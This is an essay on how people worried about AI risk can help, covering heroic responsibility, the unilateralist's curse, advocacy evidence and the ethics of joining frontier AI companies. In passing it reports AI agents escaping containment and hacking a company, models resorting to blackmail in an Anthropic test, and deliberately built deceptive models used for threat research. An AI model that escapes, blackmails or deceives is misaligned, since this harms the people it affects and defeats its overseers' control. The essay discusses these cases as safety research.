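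Many employers would dislike an employee taking responsibility for the whole outcome. One reader, apparently from experience, says that business owners resent employees who take charge of things the owners want to control, that they often don't notice when someone has quietly fixed a problem, and that an employee who looks for the cause of a failure may discover a crime. These are good reasons to expect little thanks. They also suggest that the employee should tell people what she is doing, since a manager who finds out later will trust her less, but they don't show that she should do only what her job description requires.

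### A hundred people with a hundredth of the problem each

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, have argued about whether more of them should think like Harry. In a talk to organisers of university groups, one said the world would be much better if more effective altruists did. He thought the movement had become timid and slow, partly because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors. The exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The speaker condemned what FTX had done but regretted the loss of its ambition.

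A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if a hundred people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve it, but if each tries to solve all of it and manages only 0.01%, together they solve 1%. The critic expected that many of the hundred would also make things worse. They would cut corners because everything seemed urgent, or leave a useful job because they couldn't see how it would solve the whole problem. They would undervalue management and maintenance. They would also pursue long shots, having convinced themselves that a plan had a 1% chance of working when the real figure was closer to 0.0001%.

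The speaker answered that neglect does far more harm than overreach. Billionaires could do much more about poverty or AI risk, and most people never question what their society expects of them. These failures get less attention because nothing visibly goes wrong when someone does nothing. He had never heard of anyone refusing a job because it wouldn't solve everything. He thought the disagreement depended on how well things would go if people carried on as they are, and on how easy it is to do good compared with doing harm. He was pessimistic about the first and fairly optimistic about the second, as long as people stick to commonsense ideas of what is good.

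The critic and the speaker were partly answering different questions. The critic accepted that it would be good if the wider world thought more like effective altruists, but was only advising people who already do. The speaker called this a fair point. So heroic responsibility may be useful advice for an engineer who has never thought about where his work leads, but bad advice for the analyst who already lies awake over it and is, unfortunately, more likely to read such advice.

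The critic's arithmetic also assumes that the problem comes in a hundred pieces, each with an owner. *Path to Victory*, a post about how people in AI safety should divide the work, warns them not to expect a central authority to make a plan and assign the tasks. In the pharmacy case, nobody owned the dose test. Someone has to look for the missing pieces. That person needs to keep the whole outcome in view, but doesn't have to do everyone else's work or feel guilty about all of it. One person in a team may be enough, or people could take turns. *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022), which complains that effective altruists achieved too little during the covid pandemic, likewise holds that a group can be the responsible adults in the room without each member feeling responsible for the world.

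### Did the idea feed the race between companies?

Wei Dai, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since long before today's AI companies existed, thinks the attitude has done serious damage. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he lists several lasting effects Yudkowsky had on the field, including the plan to race to build a friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one. Dai says he opposed this plan from the beginning and that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it. One reader still defends the plan and sees no contradiction between racing to build a safe system and trying to ban unsafe ones.

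Dai makes a similar charge against heroic responsibility, or against an equivalent idea that people could have reached without reading Yudkowsky. Several companies are racing to build superintelligence. Nobody has consented to the risk on humanity's behalf, and each company can say it is trying to save the world. Dai also mentions OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, only for him to return within days. If Altman believed the board was obstructing the mission, heroic responsibility would seem to have obliged him to fight it.

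Dai's underlying argument is that people can't easily see through their own biases. If they could, Dai thinks it might be safe to tell them to get the job done no matter what. Instead, societies limit the damage from bias with boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers. Someone who thinks the outcome is theirs to secure has a reason to bypass these safeguards when they get in the way. Other people also find it harder to object, because they have already agreed that getting the job done matters more than respecting the board.

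One reply was that Dai had confused responsibility with the desire for power. People who take responsibility for a problem tend to work on it for decades and turn down money or prestige that would distract them, while people who want power switch causes when the rewards are elsewhere. James Watt changed the world more than most politicians of his time by improving the steam engine. Dai answered that Yudkowsky, who invented the term, had proposed building an AI that would take over the world to make it safe. If even he misapplied the idea, Dai argued, other people predictably will too. The reply was that when Yudkowsky proposed this, building AI hardly looked like a way to become rich or powerful.

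Others replied that heroic responsibility has moral limits. Yudkowsky has written a great deal about keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high, and on this reading heroic responsibility obliges people to succeed without breaking those rules or deceiving themselves. Founders of ordinary companies also fight their boards, and may do so by legal and honest means. Someone else suggested adding a rule against actions that a large group of people would consider very harmful to them. Dai thought this rule was untested and might not work, and that spreading an idea that weakens people's existing protections was irresponsible until someone showed that the rule worked.

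The causal part of the charge is hard to establish. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, so the influence was real, but Altman was talking about interest in advanced AI in general. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman reasoned that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This reasoning combines the excuse from replaceability with confidence in one's own good intentions. It doesn't depend on a theory of responsibility, and rivals who had never heard of Yudkowsky could reason the same way.

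Dai's more general worry seems right to me only in part, or rather, right about some people more than others.

A chief executive who bypasses his board removes one of the few checks on a powerful company, while an evaluator who keeps asking about drug doses removes no check and may even be acting as one. But people without a leading role can sometimes also do great damage alone, for instance by publishing something dangerous.

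### When any one person can act

Suppose twenty researchers at different institutions independently discover a simple way to remove the safeguards from a widely used model, and each could publish it as a warning. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each researcher has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 88%. With five researchers it would be 41%. Although each researcher is quite reliable, the outcome in effect depends on whichever one most overestimates the value of publishing.

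Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises even when everyone wants the common good but they disagree about how to serve it. It also works in reverse. If any of the ten evaluators could veto the standard dose test, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 65% chance that somebody blocked it.

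The figures depend on the errors being independent. If all twenty researchers had read the same misleading article, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that somebody published would be closer to 10%. But they would also gain less from asking each other for advice.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do this. The first is to talk to the others and share the evidence. This is the most natural remedy, but rival companies may be unable to do it, and discussing a dangerous secret can spread it.

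The second is for each person to take the others' judgment into account without talking to them. Suppose a researcher starts with no view about whether publishing is good, and everyone's judgment is right 90% of the time. After thinking about it, she is 90% confident that she should publish. If she learns that one equally reliable colleague reached the opposite conclusion, her confidence should fall to 50%, and if a second colleague did too, to 10%. This works only if the colleagues have considered the question. Other clerks at Elder Dempster presumably handled the same cargo lists as Morel, but if they never compared what went out with what came back, he could not infer anything from their silence.

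The third remedy is to defer to a majority or to someone the group has chosen to decide. A majority vote among the five researchers would lower the chance of wrongly publishing from 41% to about 1%. But deferring can do harm when most people are wrong. For example, publishing might be the right thing to do, perhaps because criminals already use the trick and the public doesn't know, while each researcher has a 60% chance of wrongly holding back.

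| Five researchers | Chance of the wrong result if anyone may publish | Chance of the wrong result if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is harmful, and each has a 10% chance of error | 41% | 1% |
| Publishing is right, and each has a 60% chance of error | 8% | 68% |

A researcher doesn't know which row she is in. She can ask whether her colleagues have a reason to make the same mistake, such as a shared employer that would lose money. She can also ask how bad a mistake would be. If Morel had misread the trade figures, Leopold's defenders could have corrected him in public, but nobody can take back a published method for disabling safeguards. The case for deferring is much stronger when the harm would be permanent. A researcher who fears that the majority is wrong can often tell the developer or a regulator privately before she tells everyone.

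### Limits on means

Harry tells Hermione that she can follow the rules and still not have done her duty. This doesn't mean she may break them, and most of what the evaluator could do about the drug doses breaks no rule.

Yudkowsky had defended strict limits before he wrote the novel, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that seizing power or hurting a rival would benefit everyone. He concluded that a person who finds a persuasive argument for murder should suspect the argument and keep to the rule against murder, even when breaking it seems to be for the best. This answers Dai's point about bias because the rule doesn't depend on the judgment of the person it restrains, but it doesn't protect anyone from a person who ignores it.

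Believing that AI is dangerous does not justify violence against the researchers who build it, mainly because they have a right not to be attacked. Even someone who cared only about results should expect violence to fail, since companies can replace a researcher, and an attack would discredit the people trying to persuade governments. The unilateralist's curse is especially strong here, because among thousands of frightened people, the one who decides that killing is justified will almost certainly be one of the most mistaken, and he can't undo a killing. People who fear AI are sometimes asked why they don't support violence if they really believe in the danger, which assumes that strong belief leads to extreme acts. But campaign groups that oppose the race to build more powerful AI publicly condemned violence in 2026, and the speaker who wanted more heroic responsibility also insisted on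 non-violence and hard constraints.

The limit can't simply be the law. Oskar Schindler, another hero Wentworth's readers mention, saved about 1,200 Jews by employing them in his factories and bribing Nazi officials. His bribes protected people from murderers, and he knew the danger was real without relying on a disputed forecast. An engineer who wants to sabotage a training run is relying on a forecast that many informed colleagues reject, and usually has other options left.

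The evaluator in the pharmacy case certainly took responsibility for the whole outcome. She could have asked the manager to say who would test the doses, offered to write the test herself, and taken the question to his superior if he did nothing. If everyone had refused and the patient had died anyway, Harry would wrongly say that it was her fault.

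## Which kinds of help need no authority?

The evaluator needed no authority to ask who would test the drug doses, but her question could protect patients only if the manager acted on it. Most help from people who don't lead likewise reduces risk only if several other people each act in turn. Someone choosing between kinds of work can therefore ask who would have to act after them, and which of those people is least likely to do so.

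### Research, evaluation and security

An evaluator who finds a fault reports it to a manager, who then delays the release or has engineers fix the model. The manager's decision is the step most likely to fail, because a delay costs the company money.

For alignment research to help, a researcher has to devise a training method that works on present models, companies have to adopt it, and it has to keep working on much more powerful models. Adoption may be fairly easy. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) expects companies to take up most good technical safety ideas soon after someone invents them. He is probably right about methods that make a model more pleasant to use, but less likely to be right about methods that would delay a launch by three months.

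It is harder to know whether the method will keep working. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, explained why in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023). The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years while he was doping, and a model that passes its safety tests may similarly be good only at passing them. Karnofsky therefore wanted more people to do what he called threat assessment. For example, a researcher might carefully build a model that deceives people, to learn how training produces deception and whether known techniques remove it. A clear demonstration could also persuade officials who ignore theoretical arguments.

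A security engineer reduces risk by stopping thieves from copying a powerful model and running it carelessly. She has to protect every way in, because a thief needs only one. Even if she succeeds, the model's owner may still run it carelessly. She also has to keep AI systems from escaping. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes an incident in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company, and says this may be the most important early warning so far.

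### Helping other people do the work

Managers and operations staff reduce risk by making other people more productive. Suppose a safety institute has ten researchers who each find ten faults a year. Priya would find only four as a researcher, but she is an excellent manager who would stop people from duplicating tests and get new staff working sooner. If she ran the team, the ten researchers would find 18 more faults a year, so she would do far more good as their manager.

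It can make sense for Priya to manage even if somebody else would do it better. Economists say that a person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less to do it than other people would. Suppose the institute has one research post and one management post to fill, and Tom is better than Priya at both jobs. He would find 16 faults as a researcher or add 20 as a manager.

| | Faults from the research post | Faults added by the manager | Total |
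|---|---|---|---|
| Tom researches and Priya manages | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Priya researches and Tom manages | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The institute would find more faults with Priya as manager than with Tom, even though Tom would manage better and would add more by managing than by doing research. If Tom managed instead, the institute would find two more faults because of better management but twelve fewer because of weaker research. The size of the team also matters, because with only two researchers to manage, Priya would add 3.6 faults, slightly fewer than she would find by doing research herself.

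The weakest step for Priya is choosing whom to support. If nobody with authority reads the team's reports, helping the team find 18 extra faults protects no one, however well she runs the office.

Donors have the same problem, and they also have to consider what other donors will do. If a large funder would have filled a group's budget anyway, a gift of $1,000 mostly frees $1,000 for whatever the large funder supports next. A small donor probably adds more by giving to useful groups that large funders avoid. In 2023 Karnofsky saw few obvious places to give, and suggested that people might set money aside for later. There are more options now. *Take Action*, advice to the public from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, lists eight organisations besides MIRI that accept donations.

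### Research or advocacy?

These advisers disagree most about whether people should do research or advocacy. Karnofsky thought the biggest opportunities came from full-time jobs, because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else. His list of jobs began with research and engineering, and he recommended spreading the message mostly as an option for people who weren't ready to change careers. MIRI nearly reverses these priorities, mainly asking many readers to start conversations about the risk of extinction. It thinks alignment research matters more in the long run than in the short run.

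Karnofsky and MIRI differ because of their forecasts. Karnofsky hoped that techniques known in 2023 might keep the first very powerful systems safe long enough for those systems to help with the rest of the research. If he was right, another good researcher might help to make those crucial early systems safe. MIRI thinks the odds of aligning a superintelligence are very low, and that alignment research often makes models more capable as well. If that is right, another good researcher will achieve little unless governments first stop the development of superintelligence.

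Karnofsky and MIRI both recommend security work. Karnofsky thought that one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment. MIRI considers security a lower priority than stopping development, but thinks it could allow more time to reach an international agreement. Such an agreement would be of little use if thieves already had the model.

80,000 Hours lists research, policy, security, operations, communication and elected office side by side. It tells readers to judge a job by the organisation's mission, team and place in the field, the role's influence, and their own fit. This is sensible advice for a large and varied readership, but it doesn't much help someone who could do either research or advocacy well. 80,000 Hours also expects most people early in their careers to need one to three years to gain relevant skills. Anyone who fears a catastrophe within two years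 may have to choose something they can already do, which for most people isn't alignment research.

Green-Lowe's argument is narrower than MIRI's because he has no complaint about technical research. He objects that American work on AI governance (the laws and institutions that control AI) has about three researchers for every advocate. He thinks people already understand the main problem, which is that a chief executive who releases a model too early gets much of the profit and bears little of the harm. Changing that takes political effort. He thinks it is already clear that developers should have to consult somebody else, such as an auditor or an insurer, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

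Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for the campaign group ControlAI, agrees that advocacy needs more people but puts less weight on the ratio. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that politicians with two to five staff don't have time to search for technical papers. She also says their questions sometimes took her team months to think through, so advocates still need research. The ratio seems a poor guide for an individual. An advocate will add more than another researcher if there is a good proposal that no legislator has heard of, but a researcher will add more if legislators are asking questions that nobody can answer.

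### Writing to legislators

A constituent writes to her member of parliament (MP), who agrees to a briefing and then supports a campaign. Enough other MPs do the same that ministers take notice, parliament passes a law, and companies obey it. There is some evidence about the early steps.

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the group began with no contacts in parliament and about three staff working on outreach. Of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed. A year earlier, ControlAI had reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it won over one in three. García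 Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and that after 40 or 50, politicians began to introduce their colleagues.

These numbers come from people with an interest in the result. Two members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the assessment, and they disclose this. The assessment also had no comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't.

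British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, and in the same assessment lgonza and the co-author estimate that these directly won five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took five minutes, each signature took between 80 and 170 hours of the public's time. Three staff working for sixteen months spent about 60 hours on each signature, so an hour of a volunteer's time was roughly a third to three quarters as productive as an hour of a professional's. These are averages, though, and the first letter an MP gets about AI probably matters more than the fiftieth.

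The weakest step comes later, between support and legislation. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but by May the House of Commons hadn't considered it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, which ControlAI drafted, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the campaign had more than 125 supporters, so the total may have grown little since May. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI.

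Public pressure can lead to a law. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign in which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs about climate change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations, and most people already accepted that climate change was a problem.

American campaigners also claim credit for the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a campaign page, says this happened because Americans spoke up. They may be right, but Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban, and the page offers no way to separate their influence from that of ordinary callers.

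The effect of answering a government consultation is even harder to trace. The White House received more than 10,000 comments before it published its AI Action Plan in 2025, but that number doesn't show whether any comment changed the plan.

Advocacy can also backfire. One reader of Green-Lowe's essay thinks Republicans turned against AI safety simply because the Biden administration had adopted some of its proposals. Green-Lowe thinks Republicans are less opposed than that, but he blames advocates for supporting an executive order that only one party backed. He advises them to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

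### Telling the public

A person can also reduce risk by talking to neighbours or making videos about AI risk. This works only if listeners become concerned, act on that concern, and demand something that would reduce the danger. Many people are already somewhat concerned about AI, so the main difficulty is getting them to act and to demand something that would help.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to test which messages might get people to act (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative.

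Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also scored well, and were the most consistent. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

The method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages they prefer, not how many people any message would persuade to act. Respondents might have ignored all 18 in daily life, or acted on several. Nobody checked whether they later signed anything or contacted anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The paper's summary lists existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results, people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

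People in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So job loss, the winning theme, may be more likely to worry people than to get them to write to anyone.

ControlAI's experience also suggests that the audience matters. Parliamentary staff and some MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians did. Those politicians had usually heard a long explanation and could ask questions, whereas the survey respondents saw only short messages.

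### People from outside the field

AI safety work has long been done by a fairly small circle of researchers, donors and policy specialists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that it needs many more ordinary people. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He expects people already harmed by AI to fight hardest. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants regular people to talk about it in their own communities.

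In the legal part of the field, a small circle can be useful and still hard to join. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss interviewed 53 people and closely observed one organisation to study lawyers and other legal advocates who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. These advocates had developed what he calls a priorities methodology, a set of formal procedures for choosing the goals and strategies with the greatest impact and limiting their own biases. Bliss regards this as an innovation in lawyering for social change, but he finds that it creates tensions when the advocates try to mobilise more people. One interviewee said lawmakers ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". The study is good evidence of how these advocates work, but it didn't measure whether they made anyone safer.

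The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will stop campaigning about the risk of extinction, and that a badly run one could waste the field's credibility with officials. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want a broad movement, concede that public anger about chatbots and children might lead only to age limits, though they hope it will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release.

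Leicht's objection has no force for someone mainly worried about present harms. For someone who fears extinction, it is a good reason to choose demands carefully but a weak reason to keep other people out. A patients' group that demanded dose tests before any medical sale would help the evaluator get a testing rule that could later cover other dangers. An outsider, such as a pharmacist who tells her MP about wrong answers she has seen, may also have an advantage that no researcher has, because she is describing her own work and the MP has a reason to listen to a voter.

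### Do small acts replace larger ones?

The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* offers Americans a form that finds their representatives, writes a message about unsafe AI and sends it for them. People may click, feel they have done their part and do nothing harder. MIRI warns against the similar mistake of choosing an action just because something must be done.

Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good act makes people feel freer to behave badly or less obliged to do more good. In an early experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who had just rejected blatantly sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies had found larger effects than unpublished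 ones, so the true figure may be lower. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method gave an effect of 0.18 and another roughly zero.

Research on small political acts is also mixed. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards, which is the opposite of licensing. But Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) found that people who showed token support in public were less likely to give real help later than people who showed it in private, and this may be because the public act had already satisfied their wish to look good.

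Most such experiments measure what people do soon afterwards, so they are weak evidence about whether people ever sign a petition instead of changing careers. They give an engineer little reason to avoid sending a letter, though she might do better not to announce it.

Another worry is time. A letter takes a minute, but an evaluator who hands out leaflets every Saturday has fewer hours for other things. If the dose test still isn't written and she is one of the few people who could write it, she should probably let someone else hand out the leaflets. MIRI's proposed march in Washington partly avoids this problem, because people pledge to attend only if 100,000 others pledge too, so she wouldn't have to give up a day unless that many did.

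## Should someone who fears the technology work for a company that builds it?

Many of the research, evaluation and security jobs that could reduce AI risk are at frontier developers, so someone who fears the technology may have to decide whether to work for one.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job, which supports them all, strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research along faster than George would.

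A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total results, would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objects that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others will do if we refuse. If George has to abandon his opposition to these weapons whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would produce better results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams uses "integrity" to mean roughly this connection between a person's deepest convictions and their actions.

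Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should. So a person who believes that taking a job would lower the chance of human extinction can't cite Williams as a reason to ignore that consequence.

George's position also differs from that of most AI safety staff. He would help mainly by working slowly, which means deceiving his employer, whereas a safety researcher helps by doing the job well. George also objects to the weapons themselves, while many people who fear AI object only to how fast and how carelessly companies are building it. A researcher who believes above all that AI must be safe could act on that belief inside a company, but an engineer who thinks nobody should train the next model is much more like George.

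### Rotblat and Wiener

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Hitler from using his. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief had a thick file that made Rotblat out to be a spy. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official reason given was worry about his wife in Poland.

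Rotblat wondered why other scientists with the same motive had stayed. They most often said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has more recently interviewed researchers at frontier developers. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), many expect enormous benefits from AI, many are convinced that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and some want to secure money for their families before the disruption comes. The interviews were off the record, so nobody else can check how common each motive is. The belief that someone will build it anyway resembles Rotblat's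 reason for joining the Manhattan Project.

But Rotblat's reason depended on a fact about Germany, and he left when that fact changed. Someone who joins an AI company to get ahead of a less careful rival may never have the same reason to leave, because there is usually another rival. By the time Rotblat left, Groves already saw the Soviets as the rival instead of the Germans.

Rotblat's departure probably did nothing to delay the bomb. He couldn't explain it to his colleagues, so it couldn't persuade them either. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Those who stayed and objected had no more success at the time. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, and two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima. Rotblat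 had more influence afterwards. He moved into medical physics, helped to start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener faced a smaller decision when a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. He refused in a letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He thought that the missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that scientists who did such work gave unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He admitted that his protest was "pro forma", because the company could get the paper elsewhere. But he was glad of the chance to raise the issue, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter.

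*Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), a column in a socialist newspaper, described Wiener's refusal to give the company the paper as honourable but "of limited utility". This is fair if the only question is whether the company got it. But the refusal also left Wiener free to criticise, and according to The New York Review of Books, he decided to spend much of his time educating the public about new technologies.

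### Reasons to join or stay

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is probably the most careful statement by someone who joined such a company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly writing about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. He moved to Anthropic to help write the constitution that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He includes Anthropic when he says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

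His main reason for going anyway is that some useful work is easier, or only possible, inside a frontier company. Staff can study a model before its release and change how the company trains it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, likewise argues that only a competitive frontier company can reduce the risk in certain ways.

Some of this research is meant to influence people outside the companies. Anthropic's researchers devised a test in which models resorted to blackmail, and one of them said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test was useful, but it is weaker evidence for joining than it looks, because the published study covered models from several companies, and outsiders could also have tested most of the models.

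Insiders might also influence the company's decisions. Carlsmith hopes that Anthropic will set good standards for the industry, support sensible regulation and share evidence of danger. But he is wary of any plan that depends on the company doing these things when they would cripple its business, which is when insiders' influence would matter most.

Another argument is the older chemist's, that a worse person would otherwise do the work. It turns the excuse of replaceability into a reason for taking the job. Carlsmith applies the argument to Anthropic as a whole, and finds that he feels worse about a world without the company. He adds that imagining that world means imagining what all its staff would be doing instead. If most of them would be making rival companies' models more powerful, Anthropic looks better than if they would be working for governments and universities.

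Finally, AI could do a great deal of good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at 10–25%, but he also promises a world without poverty or disease. Such benefits are a good reason to want AI eventually, but a poor reason to hurry if more time would make it much safer. About 0.8% of the people now alive die each year. If advanced AI would stop all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, then 0.8% of living people would die because of a year's delay. But if companies used that year to reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, the delay would on average save 2% of living people, more than twice as many, without counting future generations. Carlsmith also denies that the benefits justify the present risk, and thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else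 might build it anyway.

### Reasons to refuse or leave

An employee normally helps the employer do whatever it is already doing. Carlsmith accepts this as a first approximation, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm unless their particular work strongly counteracts it. His own work might be an exception. An operations manager who recruits for every team has a weaker case for being one, because faster hiring speeds up the training of new models as much as it helps the safety researchers.

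A respected critic who joins a company also makes it look more trustworthy. Carlsmith wrote his long post partly to prevent this, by saying exactly how far he endorses Anthropic. But few legislators are likely to read it, and the company can truthfully say that someone with his views chose to work there. Others worry that too many people who care about safety already work at Anthropic, where they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it. Carlsmith concedes this and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

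The conflict of interest created by pay is harder to dismiss. Frontier developers pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which loses value if the company slows down. One reader told Carlsmith that anyone who judges whether a model is safe should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the equity for now, because he could donate some of it and because he cared about his freedom and helping his family.

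Another Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed the equity affecting him when he argued for things that would cost the company money. Someone quickly pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them. The employee then mentioned pressures he thought were stronger, including his friends at work, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. If he is right, giving up the equity would remove only part of the bias. Carlsmith hopes to protect his judgement by keeping in touch with people who disagree. It also helps that he published his views before he joined, so others can see if they change.

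Elmore, the campaigner for a pause, called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his post "grade A cope", meaning a comforting rationalisation. A bad motive would not make his argument wrong. But the argument relies on his own estimates of how much good he can do and how good Anthropic is, which nobody else can easily check, so it is reasonable to ask what he stands to gain. His post would be more convincing if he had turned down the equity.

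### A one in four chance of a horrible mistake

Carlsmith went to work on Claude's character. Another Anthropic employee works on making models more capable, which is harder to justify. He wrote in an online discussion that he does this work because he thinks it reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but he put the chance that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%.

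Whether such a job is worthwhile depends on how much good it does if the person who takes it is right and how much harm it does if they are wrong.

- The expected good is 0.75 × G, and the expected harm is 0.25 × H.
- The job is worthwhile only if 0.75 × G is more than 0.25 × H, so H must be less than 3 × G.

For example, if he is right and his work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it must raise that chance by less than 0.003 points if he is wrong.

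This condition isn't unreasonably hard to meet. If the theory behind a careful company is true, speeding it up may do about as much good as speeding up a careless one does harm. He could also limit the harm by resigning once he saw he was wrong. However, he called the possible harm immense and didn't say the same of the good.

The limit of three also holds only if he would otherwise do nothing useful. Suppose G is 100 and he would be certain to do 20 units of good in a job at a public institute. The company job is then better only if 75 − 0.25 × H is more than 20, so H must be below 220 rather than 300.

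The limit is sensitive to the 25%, too:

| Chance that the job is a mistake | The harm must be less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the good |
| 25% | 3 times the good |
| 40% | 1.5 times the good |
| 50% | the good |

Employees' estimates may be too low, because they have money at stake and because the people who choose to work for a company are mostly those who judged it most favourably. This employee thinks that doing the same work at rival companies is probably quite bad for the world. Some of the rivals' staff presumably think the reverse, so at least some of them must be wrong.

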